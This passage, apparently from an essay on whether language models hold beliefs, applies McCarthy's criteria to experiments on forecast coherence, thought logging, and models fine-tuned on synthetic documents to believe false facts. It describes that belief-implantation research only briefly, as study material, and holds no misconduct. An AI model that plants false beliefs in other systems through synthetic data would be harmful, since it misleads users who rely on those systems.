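| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |

Smolin and Wilder had to restrict the formula because a single real number can encode any behaviour if the rules for reading it are complicated enough. Causal abstraction is trivial without limits on the map for the same reason. In their formula, as the degree of belief rises, an action can only become steadily more likely or steadily less likely. Even with this restriction, the formula worked well for the most capable models. Given pairs of cases with different outcomes, it usually ordered them correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. It did much worse for less capable models. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the results.

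This is good evidence that one belief predicate can fit a model's answers to differently worded questions about the *same* uncertain fact. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for giving up on behavioural evidence. But McCarthy's criteria also require beliefs about different facts to fit together.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested how coherent language models' forecasts are, using events generated from stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a share will rise and 0.5 that it won't, someone can sell it two bets that each pay $1, one on each outcome, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the seller is certain to make 10 cents. The researchers calculated the largest profit that anyone could guarantee in this way, which doesn't require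 knowing what later happened to the shares. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details could make the incoherence ten times as large.

These results are compatible because a model can give the same forecast for one event however we ask, and still give contradictory forecasts for two related events. To describe its beliefs correctly, we would then have to ascribe to it a stable degree of belief about each event, even though those degrees are inconsistent with each other. McCarthy allowed for some inconsistency, but he did not say how much a good belief predicate could have.

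### Chalmers's thought logging

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposed a more ambitious way to interpret AI systems, called *thought logging*. A thought logging system would take a description of an AI system's algorithm, along with facts about its environment if necessary, and output a running list of the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Extended versions could also record the system's reasons for an attitude or the mechanism responsible for it.

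In McCarthy's notation, a thought logger's input describes a machine M, its state s and perhaps the world W, and its output includes every sentence p that the machine believes. A logger that worked for any machine would compute the general predicate B(W,M,s,p), which McCarthy thought nobody could define directly. A logger for one model would need only the kind of definition he thought possible, but we would still need criteria to judge whether its list of beliefs was correct. Chalmers notes that we don't have a thought logger even for people, except in a limited form based mostly on behaviour.

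### Do language models have beliefs?

The experiments can be read as showing that some language models meet enough of the criteria to have some beliefs. The model that learned about cakes from synthetic documents applied the false temperature in unfamiliar tasks and defended it when challenged. This is much more than repeating a sentence, and it resembles Stich's requirement that a belief combine with others to produce new ones. The most capable models also acted on a stable degree of belief across 16 prompts. On this reading, incoherent forecasts show only that the models, like people, are imperfect believers.

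The other reading is that the criteria conflict, so no single belief predicate is good. The clearest case is the model trained to believe in an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A predicate based on the solutions ascribes belief in the law to the model, while one based on the criticism ascribes the belief that the law is false. If both predicates are reasonably good, then by McCarthy's rule about agreement the model has neither belief.

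A single predicate could ascribe different beliefs under the two prompts if they put the model in different states. But neither prompt gives the model new evidence about gravity, so its belief would change for no good reason, which counts against the predicate under McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change. We could instead ascribe both beliefs at once, as McCarthy would for a system with conflicting files. That would describe the conflict but not explain which belief will guide the next answer.

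The first reading is more convincing for plausible facts, on which most of the tests agree, and the second for facts that contradict much of what the model has learned. But none of these experiments applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to the same beliefs in the same model. Slocum and colleagues tested behaviour and probes without intervening on the representations they found, while Tiwari and colleagues intervened but looked only at answers of "True" or "False". Researchers could usefully combine these methods on the implanted facts by altering the representation that a probe identifies as the belief about cakes and checking whether the code for the oven changes too.

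It is also unclear which machine has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder let models reason, then split each conversation into branches and compared the beliefs in them. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one conversation from those of the underlying model. M could also be a character that the model plays. McCarthy similarly distinguished Dr Jekyll's understanding of Chinese from Mr Hyde's. When a model is prompted with a false fact and gives it up under pressure, it may be a poor believer if M is the whole model, but a change of character would also explain this.
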